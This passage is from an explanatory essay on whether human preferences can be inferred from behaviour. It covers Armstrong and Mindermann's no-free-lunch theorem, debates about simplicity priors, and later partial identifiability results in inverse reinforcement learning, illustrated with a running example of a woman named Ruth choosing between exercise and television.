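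Kokotajlo replied that a pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. A brain is a huge, messy network in a varied environment, so its policy ought to need a long program. The conjecture is about how the intended pair compares with the simplest alternative, but this argument is only about the intended pair.

A made-up case shows that he is right. A shop asks Ruth to write down a random number from 0 to 99 before she bids on a box of chocolates and a bottle of wine. She bids $10 plus 20 cents per point of her number for the chocolates, and $15 plus 10 cents per point for the wine. All four figures are part of her policy, so every compatible pair must include them. Her friends think that the chocolates and the wine are each worth $20 to her, and that any number above or below 50 distorts her bids. The neighbor thinks she really does want chocolate more after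 writing down a high number. The friends' account has a bias of a different size for each product, but the only figure it adds to the policy is the neutral number, 50, which takes about seven bits to specify.

Armstrong answered that the friends' account seems simpler than it is. People have a theory of mind, an ability to read wants and beliefs from what others do, and they can't easily turn it off. This ability makes it easy for them to divide behavior into wants and mistakes, but the division is complex without it, and nobody knows how to program the ability. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find effortless are often very hard to program.

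Kokotajlo accepted this but asked again whether the division is more complex than the simplest way of producing the policy. Ruth's theory of mind may not add much complexity, because she interprets other people's behavior and any program for her complete policy already has to reproduce how she does it. It's unclear whether a short extra routine could apply the same ability to Ruth herself.

Miriam's values may also be simpler than they look. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) rejects the common claim in value learning research that human values are irreducibly complex. If Miriam gets a flu shot, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu. A few values can generate many others in this way. A shorter reward favors Kokotajlo, because the facts about bias can't add much more to the policy than the reward's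 length. But the observer has to assume that Miriam acts sensibly on her values, so this structure doesn't remove the need for assumptions about the planner.

### Judgments that vary

Armstrong and Mindermann recognize that the key question is whether the intended pair needs information beyond the policy. Their second argument is that it does, because people with the same evidence disagree about who is being rational. In 1984 Joan Miller found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behavior. She traced these to their cultures' ideas of a person, not to differences in what they knew or had experienced.

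People within one culture disagree too. In the Allais paradox, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so according to the standard theory of rational choice, nobody should switch.

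Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to this problem. When the experimenters argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds. Other researchers found that how people assess their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any decomposition of a person's policy includes information about whoever drew it up, such as their culture, their personality and how they were asked. For the same reason, they don't think an observer can simply adopt a person's own opinion of her rationality.

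Kokotajlo called it a fallacy to infer that a planner-reward pair is more complex than the policy because it contains more information. Every way of generating the policy contains more information than the policy does. For example, someone can write a long string of nines digit by digit or as a phrase that gives the number of digits. The phrase is shorter, although it also contains information about how to spell "digits".

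The experiments are also weaker evidence for the conjecture than they appear. Suppose half of all observers accept the standard theory's rule about gambles and half reject it. A description of the rule, plus one bit to say whether it applies, then determines the answer for every gamble of this kind. With c at 150, contingent choices like this would have to add well over 150 bits to the policy to establish the conjecture. Psychologists have named so many biases that these choices probably do add that much, but each experiment shows disagreement on only a few questions.

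Disagreement is a problem for Kokotajlo's hypothesis too. If Americans and Indians divide Ruth's policy differently and both divisions are reasonable, at most one division can be the simplest, unless they tie. The hypothesis would then settle the disagreement by simplicity, and neither culture would have much reason to accept the result.

### The zipped files

Armstrong answered the charge of fallacy mainly by comparing the decompositions to compressed files. Suppose one zipped file contains a picture and a small blank image, and another contains the same picture and a detailed image. If the detailed image is at least partly independent of the picture, the second file must be larger. The picture stands for Ruth's policy, the blank image for what a degenerate pair adds to it, and the detailed image for the full set of facts about her biases, such as that anchoring is a bias and paying more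 for better chocolate isn't.

Armstrong had made the point more exactly in a footnote. Let A be the shortest program that generates the policy, and B the shortest that generates both the policy and the facts about bias. Let n be the number of programs no longer than B that generate the policy. Someone who already has the policy can pick B out of these n programs with log₂ n bits, and then use B to get the facts about bias. Armstrong concluded that if B is only slightly longer than A, someone with the policy needs little more information to get those facts.

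He didn't estimate n, but the coding theorem, a standard result, limits it to at most a constant times 2 to the power of the difference in length between B and A. So if B is 10 bits longer than A, about ten extra bits are enough to get from the policy to the biases. More important for the conjecture, if the biases take 50,000 bits to add to the policy, then B is at least about 50,000 bits longer than A. As in the 2017 proof, the intended pair must then be at least about that much longer too.

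Kokotajlo objected that the comparison begs the question by assuming that the two images are independent. A photographic negative has as much detail as the photograph, but including both in a well-compressed file takes almost no more space than including one. If his hypothesis is true, Ruth's biases are similarly related to her policy, and the friends' pair compresses to about the same size as the policy.

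Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to construct the biases from the policy. But he wrote that someone would have to support that claim, and that it counts against the claim that nobody has found one.

He used similar reasoning in a short post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, which begins with the claim that people's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy. A reader asked whether this was true, since human behavior contains a lot of information. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational and always do what they want" explains all of human behavior and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. But that sentence can't be used to predict what Ruth will do tonight without the reward R_π, which is about as long as her policy. The conjecture leaves unproved whether the resulting pair is simpler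 than the friends' account.

### The search for a method

The third argument for the conjecture, which Armstrong fell back on in that exchange, is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple, explicit way to get from behavior to preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two agree, and say that such proposals have all been underdefined and disputed. Revealed preference, a more explicit method from economics, assumes that people choose what they want. It often works well enough, but someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record "indicative", though not a proof.

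Kokotajlo replied that physicists haven't finished their work either. They don't list every possible theory, starting with the simplest, and check each against the data. They use other rules of thumb, and many people still believe that the simplest theory that fits all the data would be true.

This record also deserves little weight because philosophers would have failed to find a usable method whether or not Kokotajlo's hypothesis was true. If it is true, a simple method exists, which is to find the shortest pair that generates the policy. A program could run all other programs in parallel until one of the right length produced a compatible pair. If the pair is about a million bits long, specifying that length takes only about 20 bits, so the whole search program might take a few hundred. But the bits in the conjecture measure only a program's length, and this program would run for longer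 than anyone could wait.

### When a goal shortens the description

It may be more useful to ask when a goal is part of the shortest description of something. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Describing a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws give a simpler description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, in this case the network that picks AlphaGo's moves in the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but its goal, winning at Go, takes only a few words to state.

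This supports Kokotajlo's hypothesis less than it seems to, because the hypothesis is about the planner and the reward together. A compatible pair has to predict the network's bad moves, which the goal of winning doesn't predict, so the planner may have to contain the long list of numbers.

A network that learned Go only by playing against itself is a better case for him. The program that trains it contains the rules of the game, a reward for winning, a learning method and a source of random numbers, and is probably far shorter than the list of network weights it produces. The learning method takes a reward and returns a policy, so it counts as a planner. The shortest program that generates the policy could well include the intended reward.

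The closest human equivalent of this training is evolution, followed by an upbringing. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related idea, that many biases might be a good use of limited brainpower in our ancestors' environments. They object that this idea treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". If the shortest program for Ruth's policy worked by simulating her ancestors, it might contain a reward for having descendants. Under that reward, anything she did that left her with fewer descendants would be a mistake.

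A reader of Kokotajlo's objection had a similar doubt and would have been "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that drives their behavior. Kokotajlo suspects that the simplest account of a person won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. Better theories of the brain will probably describe many components, and people will have to argue about which ones a program should be faithful to and which it should improve on. That argument would be partly philosophical, so he thinks simplicity probably isn't sufficient after all. He objected to the conjecture's reasoning but wasn't confident that its conclusion was wrong.

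He did think that simplicity guides some of our judgments about people. Suppose a man gives to charity rarely, conspicuously and to little effect. He may care about the poor and have several separate quirks that explain why he gives this way, or he may want his friends, and himself, to believe that he cares. Many of us would accept the second explanation because it's much simpler. Simplicity seems to help here, but both explanations already assume that the man is roughly competent at getting what he wants. Without that assumption, we would also have to consider that he wants nothing and donates by reflex.

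### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo's broadest objection was that the argument proves too much. If it worked for people, he thought, it would also show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics. A physicist explains the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π and the same kind of degenerate solutions.

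| | Ruth | The universe |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer knows | her policy π | the history of events E |
| What the observer wants to find | planner p and reward R | laws L and initial conditions C |
| All the detail in the function | she wants nothing, and the planner returns π | the universe starts as an empty void, and the laws say that E happens |
| All the detail in the input | she wants to follow π, and the planner is greedy | the initial conditions are E, and the laws do nothing |

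The degenerate solutions on the right are also only slightly longer than the simplest way to generate E. The true laws and conditions are complicated, they contain more information than the history, and physicists haven't fully worked them out. All three arguments for Conjecture 9 therefore have counterparts in physics, where few people would accept the conclusion.

Armstrong answered that physicists know how to separate laws from initial conditions. They also have a different goal, which is to predict what happens in this world and in hypothetical ones. This corresponds to learning Ruth's policy, which includes what she would do in situations she never meets. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their task, but an observer who knew everything Ruth would ever do would still have to decide what she wants.

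Kokotajlo thought the physicists would also have something left to decide. Someone might ask whether anyone would have launched a missile if the nuclear codes had appeared on the internet. A physicist would answer by changing the initial conditions and applying the same laws. Under the degenerate laws in the table, E happens whatever the conditions are, so publishing the codes would have made no difference. A complete record of events doesn't rule out this foolish answer, and physicists need the right division between laws and initial conditions to avoid it.

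Several readers tried to explain the difference between physics and people. The reader who doubted that people have a reward in their heads agreed that counterfactual questions require a decomposition, and that simplicity might not find a usable one even in physics. But the reader thought that if simplicity did succeed in physics, it would be because the universe really works by a simple rule that stays the same whatever the input, while people may have no such rule for turning wants into actions.

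Another reader pointed out that there is much more evidence about the laws than about a planner. The laws turn one state of the world into the next, so a single history contains a great many examples of them. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, and Ruth provides only one example of this, with the reward hidden. To learn her planner in the same way, an observer would have to see what she did with many different rewards and know what each reward was.

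Questions about the missiles may also be answerable without dividing anything. One reader suggested adding the imagined event to the record and using a good predictor to forecast what would come next. For Ruth, the equivalent is looking up what her policy does in the imagined situation. Neither method would show what she ought to get from a program meant to help her, and this is the strongest reason to think the parallel fails.

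Kokotajlo's charge also assumes that simplicity works well in science, which is disputed. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls the word "simplicity" vague and says the relevance of Occam's razor to most of science is obscure. It quotes a recent defense of the razor based on the mathematics of machine learning, but asks whether choosing the simpler hypothesis leads to good decisions. Someone who shares these doubts could accept the parallel with physics and conclude that simplicity is a poor guide in both cases.

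### The mirror image again

Armstrong also gave a reply that doesn't depend on how complex the biases are. By Proposition 8, simplicity doesn't distinguish the friends' account from its mirror image, even if everything else in Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true.

Kokotajlo thought this also proved too much. Any theory has a twisted version in which two changes cancel out, so if such versions made Occam's razor fail, it would be useless everywhere. He added in another exchange that a search for the simplest theory wouldn't choose a twisted version, because the two changes make it longer.

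That is true of twists that add length. But exchanging "max" for "min" and 1 for 0 in the friends' program adds no length, and physics has similar exchanges. If everyone called electrons positive and protons negative, every prediction about electric forces would stay the same, because the force between two charges depends on the product of their signs. Simplicity doesn't favor either convention, but nothing physicists do depends on which one they use. The choice does matter for Ruth, because a program that gets the sign of her reward wrong hides her running shoes.

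*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses the exponential rule of Ziebart and colleagues to define how strongly a policy aims at a given goal. This measure has the same symmetry, since a policy that does as badly as possible at the goal can score as high as one that does as well as possible. The paper suggests in a footnote that one might count such a policy as negatively goal-directed, which would settle the sign by definition.

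The 2018 paper's main claim is therefore better supported than its conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote in their abstract that a simplicity prior can't distinguish the true decomposition from others that lead to high regret. The mirror image is enough to support this whether or not the intended pair is close to the minimum complexity, at least up to the few bits that separate the two accounts in a particular language.

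One bit of information would determine the sign of the reward. Armstrong said he wasn't much worried about the known degenerate pairs, because about two bits would exclude all of them. He still worried about the remaining pairs that were nearly as bad, and he expected that anyone who kept adding information to exclude these would end up defining the intended pair by hand. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, though, most of this work is unnecessary, because the bad pairs are all more complex than the intended one, except for any that are equally complex.

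The reader who had raised the question of counterfactuals thought some kind of tie in complexity was likely. If N decompositions are about as complex as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1 in N. Kokotajlo answered that similar complexity isn't the same complexity. The estimate also assumes that correctness is unrelated to simplicity. The reader was somewhat inclined to see a connection between the two in physics, given unlimited data, but thought it "flatly false" for planners and rewards. Neither had an argument that could settle this.

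### Other ways to use complexity

The conjecture concerns the total length of the planner and the reward. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes a criterion from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy that uses complexity differently. For each possible goal, one finds the simplest policy that achieves it at least as well as the observed policy does, then subtracts the goal's complexity from that policy's complexity. The goal with the largest difference is the best explanation, so the criterion favors simple goals that only complex policies can achieve that well.

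All three degenerate accounts do badly on this test. If Ruth wants nothing, every policy serves her equally well, including the very simple policy of watching television every evening. If she wants to follow π, the goal is about as complex as the policy. If she wants the opposite, she does as badly as possible, so any simple policy does at least as well. The mirror image of the friends' account also does badly if she is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

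The test therefore breaks the symmetry that defeats a simplicity prior, but it does so by favoring goals the person achieves well, which is an assumption about her planner. The measure of complexity must also account for running time, because with unlimited time a short program could find the best policy for any simple goal.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proposes usefulness as another standard. Its theorems show that one can always attribute to an agent the belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail at its goal. This attribution fits any behavior, much as R_π does, but the paper suggests that it will rarely if ever be a fruitful explanation. That seems right for someone trying to understand Ruth. Armstrong agreed that the split into planner and reward is chosen by observers and is not a natural fact about a person, but he wanted to use it to satisfy Ruth's preferences.

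Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of Conjecture 9 as of October 2026, though researchers still cite the 2018 paper. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a powerful program optimizes an imperfect copy of human values. It cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that one can't infer preferences from behavior alone. It doesn't mention that part of the 2018 argument is a conjecture, but this claim needs only Theorem 1.

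## Assumptions that can be relaxed without losing the result

Theorem 1 doesn't depend on how complicated people are, but its setup is much simpler than real life. It assumes that Ruth always does the same thing in the same state, that the effects of her actions never change, and that the observer knows her whole policy. Most of the result holds without these assumptions, although the rational and anti-rational pairs depend on them more than the other pairs do.

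| Change to the setup | Does every reward still fit? | Indifferent pair | Rational and anti-rational pairs | Negated pair | Do Armstrong and Mindermann claim this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observer knows only part of the policy | Yes | Fits | Fit | Fits | No |
| Ruth chooses at random | Yes | Fits | Fit, with a noisy planner and a new reward | Fits | Partly |
| Her choices depend on the past | Yes | Fits | Fit | Fits | Yes |
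| The reward depends on states alone | Yes | Fits | Usually don't fit | Fits | No |
| The observer sees many environments | Yes | Fits | Fit in general only if the state describes the environment | Fits | Partly |
| Complexity includes running time | Yes | Near the minimum | Near the minimum if planners can read the reward's source code | About as complex as the original | Mostly |

### Incomplete records

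A long record of behavior can come close to the complete knowledge that the theorem assumes, though real observers stop recording long before that point. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if an agent keeps returning to every state, an observer can learn its policy by counting how often it takes each action in each state.

More planner-reward pairs fit when the observer has less data. If the observer visits only when Ruth is rested, the record matches two policies, one in which she exercises every evening and one in which she exercises only when she's rested. Every pair compatible with either policy is now a candidate, including all the pairs that fitted before.

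The simplicity result also holds, in a slightly different form. The simplest pair that fits the record implies some complete policy. Adding the few extra lines from the 2018 proof turns that pair into an indifferent, rational or anti-rational pair with the same policy. Each of these pairs is at most c bits longer and also fits the record. But the policy they share may not be Ruth's. For example, if the simplest pair wrongly implies that she exercises every evening, the degenerate pairs built from it imply the same.

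The result means little for very short records. If a 500-bit program reproduces everything the observer has seen, a margin of 624 bits, as in the Python example, is larger than the program itself.

### Random choices

Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic policy, but it can also cover choices that look random. Suppose Ruth exercises on 80% of rested evenings and 10% of tired ones. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann allow for pseudo-random policies, in which a fixed rule produces choices like these. Economists similarly assume that a person responds in a fixed way to the visible state and to something only she can see, such as a passing mood (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If the state includes Ruth's mood, her policy is deterministic again and Theorem 1 applies unchanged. An observer who can't see her mood just has a less complete record.

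The planner can also return probabilities directly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) defines planners this way and repeats the proof of Theorem 1 in one line.

The rational pair needs a repair, because the greedy planner picks a single action in each state and so can't return 80%. A noisily rational planner can, if the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability:

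R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s)

λ sets the amount of noise. The planner divides the reward by λ and takes the exponential, which undoes the logarithm and gives back π. With λ = 0.4, the reward when Ruth is rested is −0.09 for exercise and −0.64 for television. When she's tired, it is −0.92 for exercise and −0.04 for television. All four rewards are within the range of −1 to 1 required by the theorem.

This also works if she looks ahead. Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which leads to the exponential rule. They prove that a policy π that gives every action some probability is optimal for this agent under exactly the rewards of the form

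R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the sum is over all s′, and γ is the discount. The function v assigns one number to each state, and any v works. Setting v to zero leaves only the logarithm. Rawat and Rust note that this trivial reward fits the behavior perfectly but differs from the true one. So an observer who knew exactly how Ruth plans would still have to guess two numbers, one for each of her states.

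A logarithm is short to write in ordinary programming languages, so the repaired pair is still only slightly longer than the policy, and the usual two minus signs turn it into an anti-rational pair. The formula fails if Ruth never takes some action, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. One fix is to use a planner that picks each action with probability proportional to its reward, so that the reward can be π(a | s) itself.

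*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a close relative of Theorem 1 for choices between two options. In its model, the log-odds of choosing option i over option j are

β(vᵢ − vⱼ) + η

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the rewards, β is the attention the person pays to them, and η is a default pull towards one option. If nothing limits the defaults, any rewards fit any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For example, choosing exercise 80% of the time means log-odds of 1.39. Ruth may like exercise 1.39 points more than television and have no default. She may also like television 1 point more and have a default of 2.39 towards exercise. As the paper emphasizes, more choices of the same kind won't separate the two accounts, and neither will a larger neural network.

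### Choices that depend on the past

Armstrong and Mindermann note that their results also cover people who learn and may therefore act differently when they return to a state. The usual way to see this is to include the history in the state.

Suppose Ruth used to exercise even when she was tired, until she hurt her back. What she does on a tired evening then depends on whether she has been injured. If the state includes her full history, "tired, never injured" and "tired, injured last March" are different states, and her action in each is fixed. R_π rewards exercising in the first state and watching television in the second, and every proof still holds.

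The number of states grows fast. With two possible actions each evening, there are about a billion possible histories after 30 evenings. This doesn't affect the simplicity result, which depends on the length of a program, not the size of the table it could print. A program for Ruth's policy needs only a line or two about her back.

The same method covers a person who can't see the whole state. If Ruth doesn't know whether the gym is open, her choice depends on what she has seen and heard so far, and the state can include that as well.

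### Rewards for states alone

Many researchers, including Amin and Singh, assume that a reward depends only on the agent's state and not on its action. Every reward of this kind still fits Ruth's behavior, because the indifferent planner ignores the reward. The indifferent and negated pairs are also unaffected, because the zero reward depends only on the state, and so does the negative of any state-only reward.

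However, the rational pair usually fails. Suppose Ruth cares only about whether she ends up rested or tired. Exercise makes her tired and television makes her rested, whatever state she starts in. A rational Ruth would exercise every evening if she valued being tired more, and watch television every evening if she valued being rested more. She would alternate only if she valued both equally, and then only because of how the planner breaks ties. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because she can reach the same two states from either one. A noisily rational Ruth would have to exercise equally often when rested and when tired.

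The pair becomes available again if the state records what she did the evening before and whether she was rested or tired at the time. There are then four states, and the reward is 1 in the two that result from following π, "was rested, exercised" and "was tired, watched television." The planner has to look one step ahead, to the state each action leads to.

Restricting rewards to states narrows the possible rewards only if the observer already knows something about the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition under which a noisily rational agent's behavior determines a reward for states up to a constant. Ruth's transitions meet this condition, but if the observer doesn't know how she plans, every reward for states is still possible.

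### More environments

Armstrong and Mindermann claimed that watching a person in more environments can't settle what she wants, but in their 2018 proofs the planner takes only a reward as input. To test the claim, we can also give the planner a description of the environment, as Shah and colleagues do, and require one planner and one reward to explain what the person does in every environment.

The indifferent planner passes this test, as it did in the house with the swimming pool. The negated pair passes too. Shah and colleagues point out that even if someone is perfectly rational and plans the same way everywhere, the observer could conclude that she is minimizing the negative of her true reward.

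The greedy planner can fail when the transitions change, even if the states and actions stay the same. Suppose Ruth buys a better mattress and from then on is rested the next evening whatever she does. If she comes home tired on the first day, she now exercises, since it won't leave her tired the next evening. The greedy planner needed a higher reward for television on tired evenings with the old mattress, but it needs a higher reward for exercise with the new one. No single reward for her states and actions can meet both requirements, so both the greedy pair and its anti-greedy counterpart are ruled out.

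The neighbor's reward, R_π, fails even if Ruth looks ahead, because she gets it for sticking to her old routine whatever the transitions are. The logarithmic reward has the same defect, because under it the agent that Cao and colleagues describe gets a total of zero in every state of every environment, and so has no reason to respond to a new mattress.

A rational planner that looks ahead can explain both mattresses with a different reward:

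| | Exercise | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1 | 0 |
| Tired | 0.2 | 0 |

On this account, Ruth enjoys exercise even when she's tired, though less. With the old mattress and a discount of 0.9, watching television on a tired evening is worth about 4.74 to her, because she can exercise properly the next day. Exercising that evening and then going back to her routine is worth only about 4.46. With the new mattress she has no reason to save her strength, so she exercises every evening.

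This is a sensible account of Ruth, but the observer would have had much less reason to think of it before she bought the mattress. If she is rational and looks ahead, the change proves that she doesn't prefer television when she's tired. Cao and colleagues show that if the observer knows the agent follows the exponential rule, policies from two sufficiently different environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant, unless no reward explains both. There may well be no such reward for a person with real biases. The observer would then learn that the assumed planner is wrong, but not what the person wants.

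Every reward still fits, so Armstrong and Mindermann are right that more environments don't reveal the reward by themselves. They are more cautious in their preprint than in the later abstract, writing that observing someone in many tasks won't "necessarily" resolve the problem. More environments do rule out some degenerate pairs, unless the state describes the environment. If "tired, old mattress" and "tired, new mattress" are separate states, a reward function can reward Ruth for television in one and exercise in the other, and the greedy pair fits again.

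Using many environments doesn't make the indifferent planner much more complicated. Shah and colleagues suggest that the strange solutions arise partly because a planner may do anything at all in each environment, and they expect a simple planner shared by similar environments to eliminate some of them. But the indifferent planner can also be simple and shared. It can contain the friends' planner and the friends' reward, run that planner on that reward in whatever house Ruth is in, and ignore the reward it receives from outside. It doesn't need a list of Ruth's policies in a thousand houses, which would be much longer than one planner and one reward. The few extra lines are the same for a thousand houses as for one, so the indifferent pair stays within c bits of the simplest pair.

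In the preprint, the regret bound still holds if the program acts for Ruth under different transitions from those the observer saw, as long as the states and actions are the same. The proof only changes the sign of the reward, which works under any transitions.

### Adding a cost for running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, so a very slow program can still count as simple. Kokotajlo gave the example of a program that simulates a universe with simple laws until its inhabitants, who have been simulating our universe, write out a person's policy in huge flaming letters, which the program then reads. This program might be very short, but it would be a poor explanation of a finite mind. Kokotajlo thought a measure that took speed into account would be more suitable.

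Speed could also count against some degenerate pairs. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner has to calculate R_π for every action, and each calculation runs Ruth's whole policy. With a thousand possible actions, the rational pair takes about a thousand times as long as the policy alone.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include running time:

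Kt(p, R) = min [l(α_p) + l(α_R) + log t]

KT(p, R) = min [l(α_p) + l(α_R) + t]

Here α_p and α_R are programs for the planner and the reward, l is the length of a program in bits, and t is the time to run the planner on the reward. The minimum is over all programs that produce the pair. If the logarithm is to base 2, doubling the running time adds one bit to Kt. KT penalizes running time far more, since each step adds as much as one bit of program length.

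According to the paper's Proposition 10, the indifferent pair remains among the least complex compatible pairs under both measures. The indifferent planner doesn't use its reward, so the pair takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. The policy needn't take longer than the fastest short pair that produces it, because a program for the policy can run that pair.

For the rational and anti-rational pairs, the proposition also requires a planner to have access to the reward's source code, not just query its value at one state and action at a time. Given this access, the proof uses two wrappers, though Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch it.

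The wrapper W adds the few lines that turn a program for the policy into a program for R_π. The wrapper W′ goes around the greedy planner and first checks the reward's code. If the code has the form W(policy), W′ runs the policy once and returns its action. Otherwise, it runs the greedy planner as usual. The wrapped planner always returns the same action as the greedy planner, but for R_π it needs one run of the policy instead of a thousand.

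This trick is clever, but a skeptic could reasonably call it a special exemption for R_π. It is seldom necessary under Kt, because running the policy a thousand times instead of once adds only about 10 bits, which is small next to a c of a few hundred. It matters a great deal under KT, where every step counts as a bit. If one run of the policy takes a million steps, the unassisted greedy planner takes 999 million more. Anyone who rejects the condition can therefore use KT to exclude the rational and anti-rational pairs, but the indifferent pair remains.

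The proposition doesn't cover the negated pair. Under Kt, two extra minus signs add a few bits at most, as long as changing a sign is quick compared with everything else the program does. Under KT, the time spent changing signs could add up if the planner evaluates the reward billions of times. But exchanging "max" for "min" and 1 for 0 in the friends' program adds no length or running time.

Kokotajlo accepted that the degenerate pairs stay close to the minimum when speed counts. He replied that the intended pair might still be the best of all under such a measure, just as it might be under K, and nobody has shown otherwise. Counting speed does weaken one of his side's arguments. The short program that finds the intended pair by trying all the others needs about 2^1,000,000 runs. Kt adds about a million bits for those runs, so the search is no longer a low-complexity way to get from Ruth's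 policy to what she wants.

### Limits on the planner or the reward alone

The result also holds if only one component's complexity is limited. Armstrong and Mindermann note that requiring a simple reward favors the indifferent pair, while requiring a simple planner favors the rational and anti-rational pairs.

Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three standard degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all the complexity into one component. They remark that most such proposals came from a wish to escape the theorem rather than from an understanding of planners and rewards. The rule might also exclude the friends' account, since it is hard to see why Ruth's wants should take about as many bits to describe as her mistakes.

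It also fails to exclude new degenerate pairs. In a footnote, they divide the states into two groups by some simple rule, then use the indifferent pair in one group and the rational pair in the other. For Ruth, the result could look like this:

| State | Reward (exercise, television) | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0, 0 | Exercise, whatever the reward |
| Tired | 0, 1 | Highest immediate reward |

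Ruth now exercises by reflex when she's rested, and when she's tired she watches television because she likes it. The planner encodes half of her policy and the reward encodes the other half. Moving the dividing line between them shifts complexity from one to the other in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this may not be the simplest pair that meets the demand, but they see no reason to think a reasonable pair would be simpler.

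An even easier construction, which isn't in the paper, combines the indifferent planner with R_π. Each contains the whole policy, so they are equally complex. A single program can produce both from one copy of the policy, so the pair is only a few lines longer than the policy. According to this pair, Ruth does everything by reflex and happens to do exactly what she wants. Replacing R_π with −R_π gives an equally balanced pair in which everything she does is a mistake.

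The two constructions differ in length if we measure the planner and the reward separately and add the results, as Kt and KT do. Combining p_π with R_π then doubles the length, from about 1,000,000 bits to about 2,000,000. Dividing the states avoids this increase if the two halves of the policy have little in common. If both rely on the same 400,000 bits of habits, each half takes 700,000 bits and the total is 1,400,000. A balance rule combined with separate measurement could therefore put the mixed pairs some way above the minimum. Separate measurement might also lengthen the friends' account, since its planner and reward could share material too.

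Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that similar tricks would work for many other measures, and conclude that simplicity "of any form" doesn't seem sufficient. They have no theorem that covers every measure. Kosoy's criterion uses complexity to reject all three standard degenerate pairs, though it also relies on an assumption about the planner.

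## Assumptions that make the reward partly identifiable, 2019 to 2026

Theorem 1 requires that every planner be possible and that the observer use only the person's actions. Dropping either condition rules out many rewards, and for some assumptions researchers can now say exactly which rewards remain. But each assumption has to come from somewhere other than the behavior it is supposed to explain.

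### One known planner

Suppose Ruth's sister Nora faces the same choice between exercise and television every evening, and both affect her as they affect Ruth. The observer knows that Nora is noisily rational. She exercises on 73% of evenings, whether she's rested or tired. If the noise level λ is 1, exercise must be worth one point more to her than television in both states, counting the effects on later evenings.

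This doesn't settle her reward. As Cao and colleagues showed, one number per state stays free, and they explain why by counting. Nora's reward has four entries, but her behavior supplies only one number in each state, because the chance of television is whatever the chance of exercise leaves over. With each evening counting 0.9 times as much as the one before, both of these rewards fit her exactly:

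| Account | Rested (exercise, television) | Tired (exercise, television) |
|---|---|---|
| Nora likes exercise | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Nora likes being tired | −0.8, 0 | 1.2, 2 |

Rewards can take any value here, so a reward of 2 is allowed. If Nora likes being tired, she enjoys television 0.8 points more than exercise on any given evening. But she exercises because it leaves her tired the next day, when everything she does is worth more to her. So even an observer who knows exactly how she plans can't tell whether she enjoys exercise.

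Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of rewards left over when a reward may also depend on the next state, s′. Two kinds of change leave a noisily rational person's behavior as it was. One is potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can assign any number to each state. The person gains γΦ(s′) on entering state s′ and loses Φ(s) on leaving state s, so the additions cancel over time. Setting Φ to 0 for rested and −2 for tired turns the first row of the table into the second.

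The other change applies when an action can have several results. It raises the reward for some results and lowers it for others, keeping the action's average reward the same. Results that can't happen don't affect the average, so their rewards can be anything. Skalse and colleagues proved that these two changes, alone or combined, produce every reward that fits and no others.

Later work has extended this result while keeping the same assumption about the planner. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, and finds that the reward can again be changed by potential shaping, or in situations that have no chance of occurring, without affecting behavior. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the equivalent rewards, and gives guarantees for how closely that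 reward can be recovered from a limited number of observations.

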